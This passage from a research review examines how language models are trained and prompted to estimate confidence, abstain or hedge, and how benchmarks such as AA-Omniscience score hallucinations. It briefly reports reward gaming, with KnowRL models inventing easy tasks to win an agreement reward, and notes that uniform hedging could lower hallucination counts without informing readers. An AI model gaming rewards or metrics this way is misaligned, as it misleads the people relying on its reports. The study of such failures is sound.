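Their method, RLEC, leaves out the division. This makes the penalties enormous at high thresholds, so RLEC also multiplies all rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ and raises b from 0 to 1 during training. The factor is the same for every reply to a question, so it doesn't change whether answering is worthwhile.

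As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, Qwen3-4B's abstention rate across eight tests rose from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the requested 90%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was within a percentage point of that achieved with ordinary reinforcement learning.

RLEC mainly gives control over the threshold. He and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter model with RLCR and with RLEC, and the error rates at equal coverage were similar. But the RLEC model could reach lower coverage and respond to small changes in the target, whereas the RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1.

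The weakness is clearest on obscure facts. On SimpleQA Verified, the 30-billion-parameter RLEC model got 8.3% right when it answered every question. He et al. measured how far its selective accuracy fell short of ten targets from 0 to 0.9, and the average shortfall was 0.368. It would have been 0.375 if selective accuracy had stayed at 8.3% for every target. The model abstained more at high targets, which prevented many errors, but the answers it gave were hardly more reliable than those it withheld. On AA-Omniscience, another factual test, the average shortfall was 0.209, compared with 0.28 if abstaining had not changed selective accuracy, so the model chose which questions to answer somewhat better than chance.

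### Training a checker instead

All these methods change the model that answers. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with leaving the model unchanged and training a second component to decide which of its answers to show.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trains a checker, a small add-on to Qwen3-14B, to predict from a question and an answer whether the answer is right. The training data are 8,000 graded answers, four from the model to each of 2,000 trivia questions. The answering model never changes, so these labels don't become outdated. The baseline is P(True), the original model's estimate of the probability that its answer is true, corrected using a fit to 500 graded questions.

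| | Trivia: coverage | Error rate among answers | AUROC | Natural Questions: coverage | Error rate among answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.779 | 10.7% | 63.6% | 0.648 |
| Trained checker | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.852 | 9.5% | 43.0% | 0.787 |

This is an improvement in discrimination, because both methods judged the same answers and, on trivia, the checker accepted more of them with fewer errors. When Terven and colleagues used the 8,000 grades only to refit the scale of P(True), they gained nothing, so the checker's advantage came from learning something new about the questions and answers.

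The checker was trained only on trivia, and it helped less on Natural Questions. Its AUROC rose there too, but the threshold had been set for trivia and let through too many errors. Under the rule that penalises errors, the system scored slightly worse than if it had abstained on every question. This was partly because of the grading, as a human review found that exact matching had rejected many correct answers. Regrading the reviewed answers brought the score close to zero.

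Terven and colleagues trained the answering model by reinforcement learning, using four versions with three random seeds each, but got no clear result. Differences between the versions changed sign from seed to seed. The version with the best average score on trivia answered 27.6% of the questions, with an error rate of 22.1%. Raising the threshold in the prompt reduced the share of questions answered by about two percentage points, even in a version whose reward ignored the threshold.

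The comparison somewhat favors the checker, which trained on four times as many questions as the reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning used 504 questions, a small number for teaching a model when to abstain. Despite the extra training data, the three checkers took two hours of computing in total, compared with 24 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

### Rewarding agreement

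In *KnowRL*, Kale and Dhami (2025) have a model invent tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible for itself, then judge each task eight times. The reward is the share of judgements that agree with the majority, so the method needs no graded answers.

After up to 30 rounds of training, Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 33.6% to 43.1% on a test of whether its judgements matched its own earlier classification of tasks. The paper's abstract reports this as a 28% gain, which is relative to the starting score. Some improvement was to be expected, because the training rewards the same consistency that the test measures. Better evidence comes from an outside test in which models must tell answerable from unanswerable questions. The model's F1 score on that test rose from 56.1% to 63.1%.

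The reward doesn't depend on whether a judgement is true. A model that always agreed with itself would earn the maximum, even if it was wrong about being able to do the tasks. Kale and Dhami noticed the models inventing tasks with keywords that made agreement easy, and added filters to remove them. The gain outside the training tasks was also on questions that have no answer, so it doesn't show that the models became better at recognising facts they don't know.

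### What a trained confidence tracks

Kale and Dhami rewarded agreement because they had no labels showing which answers were correct. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained models on such labels but found that the models' confidence still tracked agreement on questions outside the training set.

Yax and colleagues used ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and a set of arithmetic problems. The models answered without reasoning first. Before training, the researchers asked the models how likely they were to get each question right. These estimates had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' actual accuracy, which is practically none.

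They then trained an adapted copy of each model, with one extra output, to predict the original's accuracy on a question before the original answered it. This prediction resembles Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) estimate. The average correlation on test questions rose to 0.73. Their topics were absent from the training set, so the increase looks like a large gain in self-knowledge.

#### Separating accuracy from consistency

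A model can predict its accuracy well without detecting its errors. If it usually gets a question right when it strongly favours one option, then reporting how strongly it favours that option will give a good estimate most of the time. Yax and colleagues measured this preference from the probabilities p₁ to p_M of the M options:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities. Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. For a question with four options, three cases might be:

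| Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 on the right option, 0.01 on each other | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 0.97 on a wrong option, 0.01 on each other | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 on every option | 0.25 | 0 |

In the second case, confidence should be near 0 if it tracks accuracy and near 0.88 if it tracks consistency.

On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high on many questions where the model consistently chose a wrong option, and it never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

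The same split appeared across the ten models. On MMLU-Pro and MedMCQA, the correlation with accuracy was on average 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency, while on arithmetic it was 0.27 higher.

#### Why arithmetic was different

The test topics in medicine and the academic subjects, such as ophthalmology and philosophy, were quite unlike the training topics. The arithmetic test problems were of medium difficulty, and the models had trained on both easier and harder ones. Yax and colleagues therefore suspected that similarity to the training questions explained the difference in results, and checked this in two ways.

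Every trained model was tested on every dataset. Models trained on arithmetic tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medical and academic questions. Models trained on medical or academic questions tracked consistency on every dataset, including arithmetic. So the ease of spotting arithmetic errors cannot alone explain why the arithmetic-trained models tracked accuracy on arithmetic.

Second, they looked at individual questions. They used a separate network to turn each of the 38,581 test questions into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured its distance from the 100 most similar training questions. The greater the distance, the closer the model's confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance explains only part of the pattern.

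Models also learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. When Yax and colleagues read the confidence from the middle of the network instead of the end, it still tracked consistency but largely stopped tracking accuracy. This rules out the simplest explanation of consistency tracking, that the extra output just copies the option probabilities from the last layer.

#### What this means for general self-knowledge

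Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because it relies on a property of the model's own state. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model succeed and fail on different topics. That knowledge helps only on topics where the model has a track record.

If this is right, training gives a model two different abilities. On questions similar to those in training, the model can learn that it tends to be wrong about something even when it strongly favours an answer. On other questions, it learns to report how strongly it favours an answer. For multiple-choice questions, anyone with access to the option probabilities can calculate this without training the model. The second ability, which generalises, is therefore useful mainly because it turns an internal signal into a stated number. It misses errors that the model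 makes consistently.

This suggests that RLCR's AUROC of 0.68 on other subjects and the 0.70 on SimpleQA after maths training may mean the models learned to report their own hesitation rather than to recognise falsehoods. Nobody has tested this directly. Both experiments let the models reason before answering and used mostly or entirely open questions, whereas Yax and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first.

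They also suggest that a model may be unable to detect such consistent errors from the inside, because it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Their experiment doesn't establish that. The classifiers in *Too Consistent to Detect* were still well above chance on errors that models repeated every time, even on a dataset they had not trained on. The two datasets, trivia and school science, may have been similar enough for a learned record to help.

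Comparing correlations is also inconclusive, because accuracy and consistency are closely related in a competent model. Trained confidence could correlate best with consistency and still contain some further information about accuracy. A stricter test would take distant questions on which the model is equally consistent and check whether trained confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

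## Acting on confidence: declining and hedging

A good confidence estimate prevents errors only if the model acts on it. When confidence is low, the model can decline to answer or answer with a hedge. In the abstention experiment of Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o had an informative confidence signal but still withheld more than half of its correct answers.

### Stating what a mistake costs

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how each outcome will be scored. In one version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer when its chance of being right is greater than t. Moon reports that they tried this on four frontier models. All four abstained more as t rose, but when t was 0.75 or 0.9 they scored lower than if they had abstained on every question.

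Moon gave the same rule to smaller open models: the released versions and two earlier training stages of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Half the questions came from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects. Some prompts also had a line telling the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often models abstained on 500 of the questions, with two larger models for comparison.

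| | Rule alone, t = 0.5 | Rule alone, t = 0.9 | Rule and reply line, t = 0.5 | Rule and reply line, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 versions | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tülu 3 8B, released | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |

Including the reply line changed behaviour greatly, while changing the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the 12 versions even abstained slightly less when the rule became stricter. Other wording changes also mattered. At t = 0.75, permitting abstention without giving a threshold produced 55% abstention, while stating the rule as point penalties produced 24%.

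A model with fixed estimates of its chances of being right should never decline a question at a loose threshold and then answer it at a stricter one. With the rule alone, models did this on 1% to 40% of questions, depending on the version. With the reply line, they rarely did. Abstaining about 93% of the time at every threshold would also fit a model that rated nearly all its answers more likely wrong than right, but those estimates would be far too low. When Moon corrected the models' P(True) values using graded answers and let software apply the threshold, the system answered 46% of the questions at t = 0.5 and got 71% of those right.

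The models also generally failed to act on probabilities they were given. In another test, Moon showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the threshold) to 1 (following it exactly), the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Qwen3-14B reached 0.46, but the threshold barely affected whether it abstained on ordinary questions, where it had to estimate the probability itself.

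*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also tested whether models adapt to changing penalties without further training. According to Moon, the models' abstention rates stayed nearly flat, and applying a threshold to their stated confidence afterwards improved their scores. But an external threshold can also fail. When Moon fitted the correction on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA at t = 0.75, the system did worse than if it had abstained on everything.

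Training on the rule helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 on trivia questions with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model then answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a looser threshold not seen in training. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share it answered at 0.75 from 1% to more than 93%. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but adding the same sentence also removed its tendency to decline.

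### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, had more success with a prompt that combines three elements: a request for the model's confidence; stated payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining; and five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. If an answer has probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, which exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only when p is above 0.7.

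After each abstention, a second prompt made the model give its best guess, so the researchers could see what it had withheld. They summarised the result as

J = share of wrong answers withheld − share of right answers withheld

J is 0 if a model declines at random and 1 if it withholds exactly its wrong answers. These are the results on PopQA:

| Model | Method | Coverage | Error rate among answers | J |
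|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | No instructions | 97% | 53.3% | 0.044 |
| | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22.0% | 0.345 |
| | Threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32.3% | 0.482 |
| | I-CALM | 56% | 35.5% | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No instructions | 100% | 44.4% | 0.000 |
| | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70% | 32.5% | 0.306 |
| | Threshold on stated confidence | 71% | 33.0% | 0.328 |
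| | I-CALM | 71% | 32.2% | 0.380 |
| Llama 3 8B | No instructions | 96% | 68.3% | 0.048 |
| | Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12.1% | 0.006 |
| | Threshold on stated confidence | 45% | 57.1% | 0.275 |
| | I-CALM | 45% | 51.5% | 0.490 |

I-CALM clearly beats just inviting a model to say "I don't know", which made Llama decline almost everything. Its advantage over a simple threshold is less certain. Zong and colleagues report an average gain of 28.7% in J, but this averages gains of 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini.

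Under the announced payoffs, all three models would have scored lower than if they had abstained on every question. GPT-5 mini would have earned about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21, compared with 0.40 for always abstaining.

GPT-5 mini also responded oddly to extreme payoffs. When a mistake lost 100 points instead of 1, answering made sense only above 99% confidence, yet the error rate among its answers stayed at about 42%. When abstaining earned 40 points, abstaining was always the better choice, but the model still gave two thirds of its correct answers. It did abstain more in that case, and overall the reward for abstaining affected it much more than the penalty for errors. Moon suggests that this fits with the flat results in open models because whether a prompt rewards abstention may matter more than how large the reward is.

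Each part of the I-CALM prompt helped. Without the payoffs, GPT-5 mini's coverage rose from 56% to 76%, but its answers became less accurate. Without the request to state its confidence, coverage fell to 25% because the model withheld many more correct answers.

### Scoring confidence by the decisions it supports

If software applies the threshold, the model only has to state a useful confidence. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a measure for this purpose, the Behavioral Alignment Score. It uses the penalty of Kalai and colleagues, so a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) and an abstention earns nothing. The software shows an answer whenever the stated confidence s is at least t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

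score if right = ∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s

score if wrong = −∫₀ˢ t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s)

| Stated confidence | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 |

BAS is the mean of these scores over a set of questions. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p, so a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Wu, Liu and colleagues derived their Brier reward from a similar average, but its loss for a wrong answer never exceeds 1. The loss in BAS has no limit, so a few errors stated with near certainty can dominate the result.

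The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3. All of them scored above zero on medical exam questions and below zero on SimpleQA, where scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o-mini. A user relying on the models' stated confidence on SimpleQA would on average have done better to ignore every answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had nearly the same calibration error on SimpleQA (68.1% and 68.8%), but Llama, which made more of its errors with a confidence close to 1, scored −2.97, while Mistral scored −1.26.

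Asking Llama for three candidate answers with probabilities, much as Tian and colleagues had done, raised its score to −0.25. Fitting its confidence to graded questions raised the score to 0.02. That removes the harm but adds little value, since a model with Llama's 19% accuracy would score about 0.19 if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones.

### Measuring whether a hedge is sincere

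A hedge gives the reader an answer together with a warning. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, argue that the warning should match the model's own doubt, a property now called faithful uncertainty. They compare two numbers for each claim in a reply:

- Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the claim, judging only by how the reply words it. A second language model estimates this.
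- Intrinsic confidence is the share of 20 further replies to the same question that don't contradict the claim.

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

Suppose a model writes "I think he was born in 1961". If the judge rates the wording at 0.7 and 12 of the 20 further replies are compatible with 1961, faithfulness is 1 − |0.7 − 0.6| = 0.9, whether or not he was born in 1961.

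Yona and colleagues compare models by averaging faithfulness within each of ten bands of intrinsic confidence, then averaging the ten results. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5. They tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA and on Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, although their repeated answers to the same question often disagreed, and they scored 0.52 to 0.57. Telling them to hedge when uncertain helped a little. The best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, but its hedges were only weakly related to its confidence.

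A model that made every claim sound exactly 50% certain would still score 0.75 on this measure, because numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 are on average 0.25 away from 0.5. Readers couldn't use its hedges to decide which answers to doubt. Scores in the 0.70s are therefore hard to interpret unless researchers also show that decisiveness rises with confidence.

### Attempts to make hedges more faithful

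Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets in *MetaFaith*. Simple instructions to express uncertainty again gave only modest gains. They also had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer instructions that describe the model as highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging language. On PopQA, these instructions raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73. Examples of hedging language without that description brought both models to nearly 0.69, so most of the gain seems to come from showing models how to hedge.

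Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, used fine-tuning instead. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions, measured how well the answers agreed, and added a hedge to each answer to match its confidence, such as "likely" for a confidence between 0.55 and 0.7. Training OLMo 2 13B on its own hedged answers raised its score from 0.52 to 0.78, and the gain carried over to two other sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

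The trained model's hedges vary, but some of its replies are odd. When asked who directed *Two of Us*, it answered that it was unlikely that Bryan Elsley did. This may accurately express the model's low confidence in its guess, but "I don't know" would be more useful to most readers.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, changed the hidden states. They built a steering vector much as Kumaran and colleagues did, but from the questions that a model answered with the most and the least expressed doubt. Adding it made replies sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. The researchers then used the vector to bring the wording into line with semantic entropy. These are averages over three sets of closed-book questions:

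| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Mistral 7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 48.5% | 46.4% | 45.3% | 43.4% |
| Confident errors | 32.4% | 22.3% | 46.9% | 29.1% |
| Hedged errors | 0% | 3.4% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Refusals | 19.1% | 27.9% | 7.8% | 21.2% |

Ji and colleagues count every error before the change as confident. They report a relative fall of about 30% in confident errors across their models. For Llama, about a third of the fall comes from errors that the model still makes but now hedges. The rest comes from refusing more questions, which also lowered its rate of correct answers by 2.1 points.

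The most recent method uses reinforcement learning. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to put a number after each sentence and reward it when the number matches the agreement among its sampled replies. The model also predicts what share of its numbers will match. If F is the true share and F′ the prediction, then

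Z = 1 − (F′ − F)²

When a reply is more faithful than the average for its group, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its advantage by 1 + Z. This gives more weight to replies whose faithfulness the model judged accurately. The reward also covers correctness and ordinary calibration, partly because earlier methods had improved faithfulness but made these two worse. A separate language model then turns the numbers into hedges suited to the reader. Liu and colleagues trained on one dataset, tested on ten tasks and report results up to 63% better than with standard reinforcement learning.

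### Counting only confident errors

In 2026, Yona and colleagues built a wider proposal on this work. They doubt that models can ever fully separate their right answers from their wrong ones, so they propose counting only confident errors as hallucinations and having models hedge answers they are unsure of. Hedging keeps the right answers that abstaining would lose and presents the wrong ones as hypotheses for the reader to check.

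They argue that this goal is feasible, while eliminating error is not. A model can avoid every error only if its output matches the world, which it can't fully observe. To be faithful, its output only has to match the model's own state, and the weights contain everything needed to compute that state. The model needs to detect that its confidence is, say, 0.6 and choose suitable words, even if 0.6 isn't the true chance of being right.

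Experiments by Yax and colleagues support this argument. They trained models to state their confidence, and on unfamiliar questions that confidence mostly tracked how strongly the model favoured one option, which is close to what faithfulness requires. The argument is weaker for long answers, because a model would have to predict how often its other possible replies would contradict each claim.

Faithfulness also depends on which version of the model it is measured against. If training with a right-or-wrong reward has pushed the probability of a model's preferred answer to 100%, every sample gives that answer, and a perfectly faithful model would sound certain however often the answer is wrong. Yona and colleagues acknowledge this as an open problem and want post-training methods that preserve the original uncertainty signal. They also warn that a model might learn to hedge whenever a question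 mentions something rare, without drawing on its internal state.

A more basic objection is that a faithful model can still mislead. A model that gives the same wrong answer 20 times out of 20 and states it as fact has a faithfulness of 1. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", still count them as hallucinations, and say that only more knowledge can remove them. But these are the errors a reader is least likely to question, and Tan and colleagues found that they are no rarer in larger models.

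The new definition can lower the hallucination count without removing any of the remaining errors. If Model B, from the comparison of two calibrated models, hedges the 50 answers it doubts, its hallucinations fall from 40 to 5 under this definition, although it still makes 40 false statements. If it abstained on those 50 questions instead, it would also be left with 5 confident errors, but it would lose 15 right answers.

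Hedging is better than abstaining here if readers check the hedged answers, because they can recover the 15 right ones, but worse if they disregard hedges, because they will believe all 35 wrong ones. Model A, which has 60% confidence in everything, could say "probably" every time and reduce its count of confident errors to zero without helping readers find its 40 errors. Yona and colleagues reject uniform hedging for this reason, but the count alone doesn't show when a model is doing it. An evaluation that uses their definition should therefore report hedged errors as well as confident ones.

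### How readers respond

People broadly agree on how to rank common hedges by likelihood, but less on the exact probabilities. The scale that Eikema and colleagues took from a 2022 meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues puts "possible" at 40–55%, "likely" at 55–70% and "very likely" at 80–90%. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues note that the use of hedges also varies between languages and cultures, but they tested only in English.

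Language models are imperfect at judging how a hedge sounds to people. Liu and colleagues compared automatic ratings of 300 hedged answers with average human ratings of the same phrases. The correlation was 0.67 for their own method and 0.21 for the 2024 paper's scoring method. This casts some doubt on the 2024 scores for hedged replies, but not on the finding that models given an ordinary prompt didn't hedge at all.

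Some evidence suggests that hedges change what people do. The 2024 paper cites a user study by Kim and colleagues suggesting that doubt expressed in ordinary language can make people less likely to over-rely on a model when looking for information. *MetaFaith* cites earlier research in which expressions of uncertainty made people more cautious and improved the accuracy of those working with AI.

Human raters preferred MetaFaith's replies to those from a simple hedging prompt 83% of the time. The 2026 reinforcement-learning method won 96% of its comparisons with the strongest competing method, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Both studies compared one way of hedging with another, so they don't show whether people would prefer a hedged answer to a confident one or to a plain refusal.

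Yona and colleagues consider the objection that users prefer decisive answers, which may partly explain why preference training makes models sound so sure. They reply that their proposal concerns factual questions, not creative work, and that in a long text a model can flag a single date or line of code without hedging everything else. Such selective hedging would be less annoying, but preference training would still remove it if raters favoured the confident version. To prevent this, a developer would have to reward replies for how well they help readers make decisions, which is harder to measure than which reply readers like.

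## What released models show

Most of the experiments described so far used models that researchers had themselves trained, prompted or corrected. Ordinary users get the model as its developer released it, with whatever threshold for answering training gave it. Released models have given fewer false answers on closed-book tests since 2025, but it is harder to tell whether they have also become better at identifying which questions they are likely to get wrong.

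OpenAI gave an early example in 2025, in its plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues. It compared two small reasoning models on SimpleQA:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Selective accuracy | 24% | 46% |

The older model was two points more accurate, but the newer model made about a third as many errors, so most users would prefer the newer one.

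These figures don't show whether GPT-5-thinking-mini is better than o4-mini at estimating which of its answers are right. That depends on its forced accuracy, the share of questions it would get right if it had to answer them all. If its forced accuracy is 24%, like o4-mini's, it withheld two thirds of its wrong answers and only one in twelve of its right ones. If it is 35%, it withheld more than a third of its right answers. If confidences follow two bell curves, as earlier estimates assumed, the AUROC would be 0.90 in the first case and 0.66 in the second. o4-mini may have had an equally good signal that it never used, since it answered almost every question.

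### How AA-Omniscience works

The most widely reported test of this kind is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The agent revised or removed ambiguous questions and used the answers of several developers' models to keep the set difficult.

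Each question has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. A second language model grades the answers and would mark "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong. The tested models have no search or other tools. They are told to give just the answer and that it is better to admit not knowing than to get it wrong.

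Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and two other measures:

net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. It uses the same values as TruthRL's reward, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt doesn't mention the penalty for wrong answers, although Kalai and colleagues had recommended stating it. Each model therefore applies its own confidence threshold for answering, and a model with good discrimination can score badly because its threshold doesn't match the scoring.

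A model that never answered would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 scored above 0, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

The test gives little credit for hedged answers. One of the grader's examples is a reply that says the model does not know who proposed a thought experiment but suggests two philosophers, one of them correct. The grader must count this reply as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues also call models with low hallucination rates well calibrated, but they collected no confidence estimates, so the rate shows only how readily a model abstains.

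### Why the rate is not the share of answers that are wrong

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right, as two models from the launch results show. The shares below are calculated from their published accuracies and hallucination rates. Here and in later tables, "withheld" includes partly correct answers, which most published summaries don't list separately.

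| | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
| Correct | 39% | 16% |
| Wrong | 49% | 22% |
| Withheld | 12% | 62% |
| Share of answers given that are wrong | 56% | 58% |

GPT-5's hallucination rate was three times Haiku's, but Haiku's answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Haiku made fewer than half as many errors as GPT-5 only because it answered far fewer questions.

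The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer the other 20. Its rate is 20/40, or 50%. If the next version correctly answers ten of the questions the first one declined and still gets 20 wrong, the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%.

A model can have a very low hallucination rate without knowing much. In one set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve this by declining to answer nearly all the questions it doesn't get right, whether those are a tenth of the questions or almost all of them.

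Any two of the published measures are enough to recover the shares. If n is the net score divided by 100, and h is the hallucination rate, then

share correct = (n + h) / (1 + h)

and the share of wrong answers is the share correct minus n.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

For the year after the launch, most published results used the original 6,000 questions. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in November 2025, answered 53% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. By April 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57%. Its hallucination rate of 86% drew attention, and bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 на вершине рейтинга ИИ* (2026) explained that this did not mean most of its answers were false. The same article gives rates of 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. *OpenAI's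 latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives their net scores as 26 and 33.

In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. Tom's Hardware's *Google Gemini 4 Argon* puts Astra's accuracy at 63%, so Sol's was about 59%. The shares calculated from these figures are:

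| | Correct | Wrong | Withheld | Selective accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 44% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 3% | 61% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 77% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 6% | 56% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 22% | 71% | 50% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 54% | 48% |
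| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% | 70% | 36% |

OpenAI's progress up to GPT-5.6 Sol fits the view of Yona and colleagues that models have become more factual mostly by learning more facts. Between GPT-5 and Sol, correct answers rose by 20 percentage points and wrong answers fell by 11, even though the share of questions the model declined to answer fell from 12% to 3%.

GPT-6 Astra broke the pattern by halving the number of wrong answers. A stricter threshold for answering can't fully explain this, because raising the threshold never produces more correct answers, and Astra answered more questions correctly than Sol. Astra must also have had more knowledge or reached more correct answers through reasoning.

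Astra could have achieved this without unusually good discrimination. Under the bell-curve assumption, its results imply an AUROC of about 0.86 if its forced accuracy was 66%, or about 0.75 if it was 70%. Both are close to values researchers had measured in models from 2024 and 2025. Sol may have had a similar signal, but it withheld too few answers for its results to show much about how well it could have chosen which ones to withhold.

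Google had made a similar change in February. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. The share of questions answered wrongly fell from 41% to 22%, and the share answered correctly rose slightly.

Anthropic's models moved the other way. Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates in Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025). But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when it was unsure, which raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%. It still scored 7 points higher on the test than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. A change of 14 points in either direction between versions suggests that the rate depends heavily on how cautious developers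 train a model to be, which can change quickly.

Jackson and colleagues found that among models with published weights, the larger ones were generally more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B was already an old model when the benchmark launched, but it had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 51%, and a higher net score than the much newer Kimi K2 Thinking.

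### A new version of the test

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that most models could already answer. It also corrected or clarified other questions and added new ones. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna, whereas Jackson and colleagues used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

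The warning matters most for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google introduced that autumn. Tom's Hardware reported that it got 51% correct on version 1, with a hallucination rate of 15%. On version 1.1, the rate is 4%, but the model itself did not improve that much in a few weeks.

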